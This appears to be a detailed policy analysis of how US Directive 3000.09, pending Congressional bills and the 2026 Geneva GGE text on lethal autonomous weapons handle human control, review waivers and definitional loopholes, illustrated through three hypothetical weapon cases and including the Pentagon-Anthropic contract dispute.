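The first review mostly covers designs and plans, while the second requires results and is therefore the better safeguard against an optimistic manufacturer. But the explicit question about non-targets comes up only at the first review, before anyone has tested the finished munition against real trucks. At the second review, reviewers would have to raise that question through the test results or the legal review.

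Neither list includes a numerical threshold for approval. If tests showed one mistaken attack in every two missions, the invented figure used earlier, the reviewers would surely find the weapon hard to approve, but their criteria would not require them to reject it.

The reviews also have no separate item for the failed data link. Reviewers can ask about it at the first stage under the item on failures, but they may accept a munition that keeps searching if they find the risk acceptable. At the second stage, the crew must have a clear procedure for deactivating the munition, but it doesn't have to work during jamming. The munition in Case B could therefore pass both reviews and still spend 110 minutes with no one able to contact it.

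Approval covers the munition as reviewed. If the service later wanted to use it in cities or against supply trucks, and that change was substantial enough to fall outside the original approval, the new version would have to go through both reviews.

The service might avoid all this by presenting the munition as semi-autonomous. An operator would select a particular column of tanks, and the crew would follow tactics meant to ensure that the seeker found only that column when it switched on. The directive allows this for homing munitions, and the exemption depends on how developers intend the weapon to function. A munition able to hunt for any armoured vehicle could thus escape review if the service did not intend to use it that way.

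### What is known about reviews and waivers

No public evidence confirms that any weapon has gone through the senior review or received a waiver. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. According to the March 2026 edition of *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

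The 2019 statement could mean either that the department had not proposed any weapon that needed the review or that the services had classified their weapons as exempt. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the documents that justify each exemption are internal.

Congress has since required more reporting on the directive and its use. The defence act for 2024 requires the department to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The act for 2025 requires annual reports until the end of 2029. These must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved and those that have received a waiver, with dates, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Under the act for 2026, the department must also tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days. The notice must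 include the rationale, a description of the weapon and the expected duration of the waiver, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

These laws make it harder to use the waiver unnoticed. They do not limit how long a waiver can last or let Congress veto one. The reports go to the committees, so the public may still not learn about a waiver.

### The dispute over Anthropic's models

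In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with the AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic would not accept this without exceptions.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's model, in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked the Pentagon how it was using the model, which made officials worry that the company might try to restrict that use. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such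 weapons might prove critical to national defence but that today's frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Defense Daily's *Pentagon CTO Confirms Work With Anthropic Is ‘Under Review’* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, pushed back on the company's concerns.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts on 9 March. A California district court granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April a federal appeals court denied the company's request for a stay, a ruling that the Congressional Research Service describes as undoing the injunction.

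The directive would not have resolved this dispute in Anthropic's favour, because it permits autonomous weapons that meet its conditions. "Any lawful use" could therefore include putting Claude in a fully autonomous weapon. The department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model this way, so the argument was about who would decide on such uses in future. The directive gives the Pentagon's position some support, because it already makes government officials responsible for judging whether a weapon is reliable enough. But the Deputy Secretary can waive their review, and outsiders rarely learn the results. A contractual ban would still apply if the department relaxed its own policy.

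OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon referred to existing policy on human control. Such a term adds little protection if that policy is Directive 3000.09, which requires an opportunity for human judgement but does not require a person to approve each strike. Unless the contract specifies a dated version of the policy, the protection also changes whenever the Pentagon revises the text.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

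President Trump gave the department 90 days to make such a revision, and that period ended on 3 September 2026. The order also requires yearly reviews and, CSIS notes, puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. One aim of Trump's memorandum, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to the department to warn against shortening tests, weakening safeguards or leaving commanders less room for judgement. In the letter (Gallego, 2026), he also asks whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body, has staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

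As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the department has issued the update, and the January 2023 edition is the latest publicly confirmed. Under the law on notifying Congress, the defence committees should hear of a new version within 30 days, whether or not the department announces it.

Congress may change parts of the policy. The draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June would write the senior review into law, so the department could no longer abolish it with a new directive. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association, and would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls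 on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports. That would help bring Case C, the targeting software, within the policy. Both bills are committee drafts, and the final act may differ.

### The Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act

A separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would change the directive's approach to responsibility. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 8 June 2026. It copies much of the directive's review process but differs on accountable commanders, records and lost communications.

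The bill requires the department to identify a "designated commander" who is accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to the choice of target. The directive does not make one person accountable for each attack. The designated commander must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force", which is much closer to the language of human control than anything in the directive.

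The definition of this commander may defeat the purpose, though. The commander is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, who may be a general far removed from the attack. Roff and Moyes would not count this as control, because they require control at the level where people decide on particular attacks. The phrase "class of engagements" would also allow one designation to cover many strikes.

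The bill has stronger record-keeping requirements than the directive, which doesn't require a record of each attack. The bill requires records of what the operators did and of the data and logic used to select targets, in enough detail to review compliance afterwards. If the bill applied to the software in Case C, investigators could see that the analyst approved each target in 20 seconds.

The bill also revives the 2012 rule on lost communications and extends it to autonomous weapons. An uncrewed weapon that loses its communications link may attack only an individual target, a specific group, or a general class or type of target that an authorised operator has already selected. The wording is ambiguous for Case B. On a strict reading, the munition must stop attacking when the link fails, because the operator never selected any individual tank. But the commander selected the class "armoured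 vehicle" before launch, and a government lawyer could argue that this is enough. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring prior selection of the individual target or specific group.

Other provisions would narrow the exemptions from review. A semi-autonomous weapon would be exempt only if it could not act autonomously, whatever its developers intended. A defensive weapon like the gun in Case A would need review if its engagement zone included a densely populated area or essential civilian infrastructure, as it might in a port. The Senate committee nevertheless based its draft largely on another proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026).

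### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is also reorganising how it buys and uses these weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under a memo of 30 November, the department plans to choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial operational capability by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's mission is to work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed weapons and equipment in large numbers.

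A new combatant command needs authority from Congress. If Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The command is supposed to have "service-like authorities", which could create a problem under the 2023 directive. Under it, the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies are responsible for designing and testing autonomous weapons, arranging legal reviews and submitting weapons for senior approval. Other combatant commands' duties mainly concern how they use the weapons. Weapons that the new command developed would still need senior approval, but unless the rewritten directive adds the command to the list, it would not expressly make the command responsible for requesting that approval.

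## Control and human judgement: the text states agreed in 2026

On 4 September 2026, one day after the Pentagon's deadline for rewriting its directive, the GGE in Geneva adopted a report on autonomous weapons by consensus. The United Nations disarmament office lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). The report contains "a set of elements of an instrument", which are non-binding provisions that states could later build into an agreement. They define autonomous weapons, restate the law on using them, require "control and human judgement", and add measures on testing, training and accountability.

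The group's chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had been revising a draft called the rolling text since 2024. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version dated 18 December 2025, recorded wording on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) that the group had provisionally accepted. Many of its provisions survived in the text states agreed in 2026, but several became weaker. According to a United Nations transcript from the week after the adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The UN makes these transcripts by speech recognition and does not treat them as official records.

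Paragraph numbers changed during drafting. Hours before the adoption, Turkey's delegate referred to the control measures as paragraph 36 and to legal reviews as paragraph 37, which had been paragraphs 37 and 38 in the previous day's draft. Negotiators were still finishing the text that evening, so the draft of 3 September is a good guide to its content but not to its exact wording.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 | Result |
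|---|---|---|---|
| Main standard | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" | Softened |
| Chain of command | Responsible chain, with a human legal assessment | Still in the draft of 3 September | Kept |
| Limits on use | Targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Number of engagements missing from the chair's proposal in the final week | Softened |
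| Military objects only | Listed as a measure | Gone by July | Dropped |
| Mission parameters | No "significant" change by the weapon without a person | No "material" change, paragraph 36(d) | Reworded |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or similar | Still among the measures in the final week | Kept |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" if the weapon cannot be used lawfully | Chair deleted it on 3 September | Dropped |
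| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not mentioned | Added by July, with explainability later downgraded | Added, then softened |
| Legal reviews | "Should" | "Must", paragraph 37 | Stronger verb |

### A looser definition

The December draft described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. Paragraph 25 of the adopted report describes a combination "operating together". Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that this is a real change, although the chair told delegates it was not. Under the old wording, a component counted as part of the autonomous weapon only if the weapon could not operate without it. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without the data.

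The new wording could cover a network in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a third machine fires, with the roles changing from one strike to the next. Sari points out that it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination forms the weapon. States might also have to review equipment that is not a weapon because it may feed data into an autonomous attack. A broad definition is harder to evade, but it could leave reviewers unsure what to review.

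### Who does the controlling

The word "human" can apply to both nouns in "human judgement and control", but it applies only to judgement in "control and human judgement". Software that keeps a munition inside a set area could therefore count as the control, with a person supplying the judgement beforehand.

Supporters of the change wanted roughly this reading. In a debate transcribed by the United Nations (2026), Britain said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be needed to comply with the law. Israel objected that people were likely to read the old phrase as a demand for ongoing human control while the weapon operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it.

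Greece and Canada preferred the original order but would accept the new one. Greece was satisfied because the surrounding text made clear that humans exercise the control. The chair's proposal allowed humans to exercise it "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh warned that this should not reduce human involvement to something remote or procedural.

The change looks less serious in light of the ICRC's statement to the same meeting that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. A fixed search area can help people control those effects. However, the new phrase makes it easier for a state to cite a technical limit as control without showing that anyone checked whether the limit suited the place. That check then depends on the requirement for human judgement, for which the phrase sets no minimum.

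"Context-appropriate" also disappeared from the main phrase. The chair's proposal moved context to its own paragraph, and Canada wanted to keep it because context determines how much control people need and whether that control should be direct.

States also changed which body of law human control must uphold. The December draft required compliance with "international law, in particular IHL". Israel feared that this would bring in obligations from other legal regimes, while Panama and Bangladesh wanted the requirement to include human rights law. The United States proposed a formula from the convention's preamble, and the chair later summarised the adopted requirement as compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict. This wording no longer singles out IHL, but it leaves room for Panama's argument, since human rights law does not simply stop applying in war.

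### The control measures one by one

The December draft said that states should ensure control and judgement through five measures, among others. The first is a responsible chain of command and control in which a human assesses the legal obligations, in particular those raised by the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. Human Rights Watch (2026) listed this measure among the key elements to preserve in its statement to the September session. Any regular army can easily show that it has a chain of command. The human legal assessment goes further than that, but the draft does not specify how close to the strike it must take place.

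The second measure requires that the people responsible for using the weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. Singapore insisted on keeping the word "anticipated", because the legality of an attack depends on what people could expect beforehand and does not require perfect prediction. Canada suggested "reasonably anticipated". A separate provision prohibits any use in which people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as IHL requires. In August, the ICRC singled out this prohibition as one the group must keep, since it gives practical form to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

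The same measure lists ways to keep effects under control. Under the December draft, states would limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The chair's proposal in the final week left out the number of engagements. Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked for it to be restored, and the ICRC disputed that it merely repeated the reference to the scale of the operation. When the chair introduced his next draft, he did not mention restoring it.

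The wording of the measures may matter more than which measures are listed. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" risked turning safeguards into options. The ICRC acknowledged that some of the measures require only that a user can do the things listed, "not that they necessarily do". A munition with an adjustable search area would meet such a requirement even if its commander set the area to the maximum. The ICRC added that the measures contain no thresholds and were therefore already a minimum, so it wanted states to treat all of them as required.

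Another measure in the December draft confined weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The ICRC wants to restore a limit to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, and cites this measure as an earlier version of that limit. The draft's wording was looser, because it also allowed attacks on objects that are military objectives only temporarily. Read literally, the deleted words did little more than repeat the duty to attack only military objectives.

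Paragraph 36(d) deals with changes to the mission. The December draft said that a weapon must not be able to modify its mission parameters "significantly", for example through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. The chair replaced "significantly" and similar terms with "material" throughout the text, a standard that Britain called more familiar to legal reviewers. If a munition switched its targets from armoured vehicles to trucks, that would surely be a material change, but flying a different pattern over the same square would not be. It is harder to say whether enlarging its search area by 5 per cent would be material.

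The last measure is deactivation. The December draft requires that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapon has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a weapon that nobody can deactivate in time still complies if it has such a mechanism.

### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

The December draft said that states should ensure, through testing and training, that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, but it used none of these four words. By July the chair had added all four as requirements, and delegations argued about them for much of the final week.

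The terms caused trouble partly because they come from engineering and have no settled legal meaning. In the United Nations (2026) transcript of that debate, Britain explained that "traceable" usually refers to reconstructing a system's life cycle, the origin of its data and the logic behind its outputs. A lawyer might take it to mean tracing an attack back to the person responsible. Britain suggested referring only to explainability. Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", since no weapon is perfectly predictable. Ukraine thought requiring predictability and reliability was common sense, because any responsible user would want both.

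The chair kept the disputed terms in his draft of 3 September and added explanations of what they required. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, he thought understanding was difficult to ensure, so he changed the wording to require only that the weapon "can be understood". A state could meet that requirement with a clear manual, even if the commander never read it, although the separate provisions on training should prevent this.

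According to a United Nations transcript, Chile regretted that explainability no longer ranked equally with the other three terms. The chair's summary of the adopted text mentions people being able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. It does not mention any of the four terms, so it does not show what happened to them on the last night.

States also disagreed about the testing requirement. The December draft called for "realistic simulations" of a weapon's use. The chair's proposal left out "realistic", and Australia and Mexico asked him to put it back. Mexico argued that tests have to reflect how unpredictable combat is. Britain doubted that simulations were necessary in every case, because other tests might establish how a weapon will perform.

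### The deleted paragraph on manufacture and transfer

The December draft said states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. It allowed states to keep a minimum quantity of these weapons for training and developing countermeasures.

On 3 September the chair deleted the paragraph. Some delegations would not accept "shall", because it is treaty language, but the chair feared that "should" would water down existing obligations. Ukraine had also asked whether the paragraph was meant to match the absolute bans on weapons of mass destruction or to create some new standard. The chair said the issue could come up again in negotiations on a future instrument.

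Austria, Brazil, Cuba, New Zealand, the Philippines and Chile expressed regret or concern. Armenia and India also wanted the text to address the diversion of weapons to unintended users. Without the paragraph, the prohibitions carried over from December cover only the use of autonomous weapons, so a state could build an inherently indiscriminate weapon and sell it abroad without contradicting them. The state might still violate other treaties, and a proper legal review should stop it earlier, but the elements would no longer state the rule directly.

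### Which provisions use "must"

On the last day, Turkey listed paragraphs 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42 among those that use "must", according to a United Nations transcript. Paragraphs 31 and 32 are among the prohibitions. Paragraph 34 of the previous day's draft stated the general rule that states may use autonomous weapons only in accordance with the law. Paragraph 37 covers legal reviews, and paragraphs 41 and 42 fall where the drafts dealt with responsibility and accountability.

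The list, which does not claim to be complete, omits the control measures in paragraph 36. Those measures were already worded with "should" in December. In the final week, Panama and others tried to keep some compulsory wording in the paragraph's opening, while Canada denied that the measures were cumulative obligations. The drafts also used "should" for reducing data bias and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Ukraine asked for "must", arguing that precautions in attack are a duty.

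The wording on legal reviews, by contrast, became stronger. The December draft said that states "should" conduct them, and the later text says "must". But the chair rewrote the paragraph to reflect that national obligations vary, and Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, understood it to require only that states meet their existing obligations. Ukraine observed that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none.

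The text uses "must" mostly where many states already accept a legal duty, and generally uses softer verbs for measures written specifically for autonomous weapons. Because the text is non-binding, even "must" adds no obligation. The wording can still matter in a later treaty negotiation, because a government that accepted it in September will find it awkward to deny the duty.

### The text applied to the three cases

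Case A, the ship's defensive gun, falls under the definition even though shooting down a missile kills nobody. Paragraph 25 covers weapons capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", and the gun could also hit an aircraft with people aboard. The gun already meets the control measures because the captain belongs to a chain of command, the navy has set what the gun responds to, and a sailor can switch it off.

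The proposal that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation could have caused difficulty. Singapore called it impossible to meet in practice, citing air defence against threats that arrive within seconds.

Case B, the loitering munition, is also covered. Losing the data link does not by itself violate any of the measures, because the munition has not changed its own mission and its targets, area and duration all have limits, however generous. If it has a timer that destroys it after two hours, it also satisfies the December wording on deactivation, but without such a mechanism it would not.

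The main obstacle to the launch is the prohibition on uses whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. As under existing IHL, whether the launch violates that prohibition depends on what the commander knew about civilian traffic. The elements would therefore add little to an investigation except a clearer list of things to look at. Restoring the rule that limits targets to military objectives by nature would not change the result, because that rule allows attacks on armoured vehicles.

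Case C, the targeting software, remains outside the definition as long as an analyst approves each target and other people carry out the strikes. The definition covers only systems that can engage "without intervention by a human being", and the text sets no minimum for what counts as intervention. The clause on nominal human input, which might have covered the software, was no longer in the text by December 2025.

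Case C could come within the text's scope if an army connected the software to armed drones that could strike without waiting for the analyst. The combined system would be *capable* of acting alone, which is enough on a literal reading, even if the army kept the analyst in place. The provision on automation bias would then apply to an analyst approving 180 targets an hour. The December draft of that provision asked states to prevent and mitigate this bias "as much as possible".

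### Who wants a treaty

Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Halfway through the Review Conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The last figure is not quite comparable with the others, because a state can want a treaty without wanting to base negotiations on the rolling text.

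These states accepted a weaker text in September largely because they saw it as a starting point. Austria called the 3 September draft a minimum basis, and Norway described it as a "razor-thin landing zone" that would need "debugging" later. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly said that the final report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was enough to launch negotiations.

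Many European states favour the two-tier approach, which bans weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulates the rest. France and Germany have promoted it together since 2021, according to the Lieber Institute, though they apply it differently. Germany wants humans to retain control at all times. France would ban systems that operate entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, but would allow "partially autonomous" ones under human control that can be exercised partly during development and programming. Britain, which did not join the 2025 statement, prefers "context-appropriate human involvement", and several Nordic, Baltic and central European states express the same preference in broadly similar terms.

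The adopted elements roughly follow a two-tier structure, which was one of Switzerland's tests for the draft and one it thought, on a first reading, the draft met. In the December version, the upper tier prohibited only weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. Existing law already forbids all of these, so a treaty on this model would not ban any weapon that is lawful today. This is why the ICRC wants to add a prohibition on targeting people.

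Opponents of new binding law disagree about human control. The United States rejects the term. Russia told the preparatory committee for the November conference that human control is an important element in complying with IHL, but that states should decide on its "specific forms and methods" themselves. It saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Turkey joined the consensus but maintained that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. In its statement, China welcomed the report and called for a mutually acceptable next mandate, but did not ask for a treaty.

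A government that leaves the method of control to each state and one that avoids the word "control" can both accept a text in which the specific measures are optional.

### The November Review Conference

The September report recommended that the Review Conference, where the convention's members assess progress and set future work, endorse the elements without prejudice to later discussions and decide by consensus how the group should continue. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pressed for states to negotiate a binding treaty within one year.

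The talks ran through the night and ended in failure just before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. That summary attributes the failure to Russian objections, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

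The conference instead told the GGE to draw up an instrument by consensus. The group has until 2028 and will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, as 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports. The new mandate goes a little further than the 2023 one, which asked only for elements of an instrument. But any state that opposes a treaty can now block the recommendation as well as the text. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not settle the outstanding issues.

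The alternative is the United Nations General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2023 it voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to adopt resolution 78/241, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons. A year later it adopted a further resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Such resolutions do not create binding law, but a majority could use the Assembly to open treaty negotiations that no single state could veto. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and a treaty negotiated through the Assembly would bind only the states that joined it.

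## Ambiguities that let states claim compliance

Governments that disagree about human control could all accept the September text because much of its wording can be read in more than one way. A state may exploit this deliberately, or it may sincerely believe that the law requires its reading, and public evidence rarely shows which. Delegates openly propose narrow wordings and put their interpretations on record, but governments do not publish the papers in which they decide that a particular weapon falls outside a rule.

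### A banned class with almost nothing in it

China told the GGE in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. In a working paper that year, it listed five basic characteristics of such weapons: they have enough force to kill, perform their whole task without human intervention or control, cannot be terminated once started, kill and maim regardless of the situation or target, and learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations.

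The ban would cover every lethal weapon if any one of these features were enough, since one of them is having enough force to kill. If a weapon must have all five, the ban covers almost nothing, because no army wants a weapon that it cannot switch off and that attacks regardless of the target, and existing law already prohibits inherently indiscriminate weapons. Under that reading, the loitering munition in Case B would be exempt because it does not learn, and a manufacturer could exempt a much worse weapon by adding an off switch.

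On 31 August 2026, China also proposed a narrow definition, limited to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that afternoon's debate. China argued that a system built to light up a battlefield should not count as a lethal autonomous weapon just because it might kill someone in extreme circumstances. That is a fair reason to exclude flares, but the wording would exempt much more. A government could describe a munition that hunts tanks as designed to destroy vehicles, although it also kills the crews. Russia had earlier proposed the words "causing death to a person", and India had wanted "designed to" instead of "can".

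The chair, Ambassador in den Bosch, rejected a test based on design because armies often use weapons for something other than their original purpose. His example was the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved very effective against tanks. On 4 September, hours before the adoption, he stated for the record that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition and that a system's purpose and primary function are irrelevant, as a United Nations transcript shows. This closes the gap that China's amendment would have opened. Panama had also asked whether a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb would escape the definition. It would not, because a subparagraph covers a lethal weapon even when a particular use only injures people or damages objects.

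China made its proposal openly, and no public evidence shows that it has used a narrow definition to exempt one of its own weapons. But as long as it keeps to the list of five features, it can support a ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to want.

### "Intended to" and "specific group of targets"

In United States policy, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it is "intended to" engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The 2023 revision limited these to groups like a particular formation of tanks. It left open whether "intended to" covers a weapon that could choose its own targets but that nobody means to use that way.

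The Geneva definition has a similar loophole. It excludes a system when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out an attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". Bangladesh feared that this wording would let a weapon pick individual targets within a broad category. Bangladesh, Panama, Colombia and the ICRC preferred "group of specific targets", which would mean a person had determined each target in the group. The chair replied that the word "group" would then be superfluous.

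On 4 September, the chair recorded his reading that a specific group of targets is one the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. On this reading, if they choose only a category and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system remains a lethal autonomous weapon. No delegation objected. The reading is close to the American definition of a group, but a speech by the chair carries less weight than the wording of the definition he was interpreting.

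In Case B, the classification can depend on the order rather than the munition. Suppose a surveillance drone has filmed twelve enemy tanks driving through the 10 km by 10 km square, and the commander can give either of two orders when launching the munition.

| | "Attack armoured vehicles in this square" | "Attack the column filmed at 09:00" |
|---|---|---|
| United States directive | Autonomous, so it needs senior review | Semi-autonomous and exempt, if this is the only intended kind of use |
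| Geneva definition | A lethal autonomous weapon, because people chose only a category | Excluded, because people determined the group |
| What the munition can hit | Anything that resembles an armoured vehicle | Anything that resembles an armoured vehicle |

The column may leave the square while the munition is searching, and some excavators may drive in. The munition cannot distinguish them from the column, because its target profile describes armoured vehicles in general. After the link fails, nobody can send it an update that the column has gone.

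A lawyer could also dispute the Geneva classification of the order to attack the column. Whatever its commander orders, the munition is capable of choosing among armoured vehicles, which supports including it. But the exclusion depends on what people determined for the attack, which supports excluding it. The chair said the two parts must be read together and did not explain what to do when they conflict.

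In the same United Nations transcript of 31 August, the delegations also argued about timing. Ireland called the exclusion a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates. The chair tried adding "and the moment of engagement", so that people would have to determine both what the weapon strikes and when. Pakistan wanted this reading because the definition would then still cover any weapon that is released against a set of targets and times its own strikes.

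Turkey objected for the same reason, pointing out that loitering munitions and "fire-and-forget" weapons, which need no guidance after launch, would no longer escape the definition just because a person had designated the target. This is the clearest documented case of a state relying on the exclusion. Singapore objected on more technical grounds that nobody can fix in advance exactly when a missile or torpedo will hit a moving target. Britain and Brazil preferred "circumstances of engagement", and the United States suggested "the timing of the attack". Bangladesh warned that a broad time window might satisfy the requirement while still letting the weapon choose when to strike. The chair's reading of 4 September explains who must determine the group but does not mention timing.

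Some of the disagreement is sincere. SIPRI describes a legal dispute over how specific a military objective must be, so a state may honestly believe that choosing a class of targets is enough.

Mexico proposed excluding a system from the definition only when people determine "the specific target or targets to be engaged by the system". To close the gap completely, the exclusion would also have to require that the system cannot engage anything else. The munition would then fall outside the definition only if it could distinguish the filmed column from other vehicles. The Pentagon could achieve much the same by replacing "intended to" with a test of what the weapon can do. Senator Schiff's bill would apply such a test to exemptions from review.

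### Counting design and planning as control

The July 2024 draft of the Geneva text, reproduced in Article 36's comments, called for "control and human judgment across the entire life cycle" of a weapon. This can mean that people must exercise control at every stage, including the attack, or that control adds up across stages, so that careful design and planning make up for little control later.

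France comes close to adding up the control exercised at each stage, since it lets people exercise some of that control during development and programming. According to the Lieber Institute, France also counts setting the limits within which a weapon operates, and holds that the degree and timing of control depend on the system, the context and the mission plan. Britain also wants control across the life cycle, and Israel counts judgement exercised through design and planning. Germany's approach covers both "control in design" and "control in use".

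Cameroon rejected the additive reading in the August debate. It argued that designing and programming a system does not establish meaningful human control when the system uses force. Article 36 similarly holds that designers should make control possible, but that control is most critical during use.

The two readings give opposite answers for Case B. If earlier decisions count toward control, a government can point out that engineers chose and tested the target profile, planners drew the search area and the commander set the two-hour limit. These decisions still constrain the munition after its link fails, so the government can say that people control it for the remaining 110 minutes. If people must have control during the attack itself, they lose it when the link fails after ten minutes, because nobody can then find out what the munition has detected or call off the attack.

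This dispute rests partly on a real uncertainty about the law. The ICRC (2026) thinks users can make the legal assessment when they activate a weapon, but only if they account for all reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes before a strike. Sari argues in a paper on target selection that one part of the assessment has to come later. He divides the duty to verify a target into four elements:

- gathering information
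- assessing how reliable the information is
- deciding the target's legal status
- individuating the target, which means establishing which actual person or object the weapon will attack.

Sari concludes that nobody can fully discharge the duty at activation, because it concerns the actual person or object. In Case B, testers can measure beforehand how reliably the sensor recognises tanks, and a lawyer can confirm that enemy tanks are lawful targets. But only the munition determines which vehicle it will hit, possibly an hour and a half after anyone last received a signal from it.

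European weapons programmes show how the additive reading could support a claim of compliance. The Future Combat Air System, a troubled French, German and Spanish project, would pair a crewed fighter with uncrewed aircraft that can carry out complex missions with a high degree of autonomy. According to the Lieber Institute, official descriptions consistently stress that these aircraft will remain under meaningful human control. That may prove true, but the assurance means little until the partners explain when people will exercise control and over what. The answer can also affect funding, because the European Defence Fund only funds projects that keep meaningful human control over lethal decisions.

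A treaty could close the gap by stating that control during design, development or planning does not by itself satisfy the requirement. It could also require that a person with current information decide on each attack, and that this decision expire after a fixed time unless someone renews it. A munition that lost its link would then have to stop when the decision expired.

### "Appropriate" and "context" without a minimum

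Almost everyone accepts that a gun defending a ship and a munition over a town need different kinds of human control. The words "appropriate" and "context" can express this by setting a minimum that rises with the danger, but they can also let each state choose any level it considers suitable, however low. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that the GGE was still debating in September 2025 what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant.

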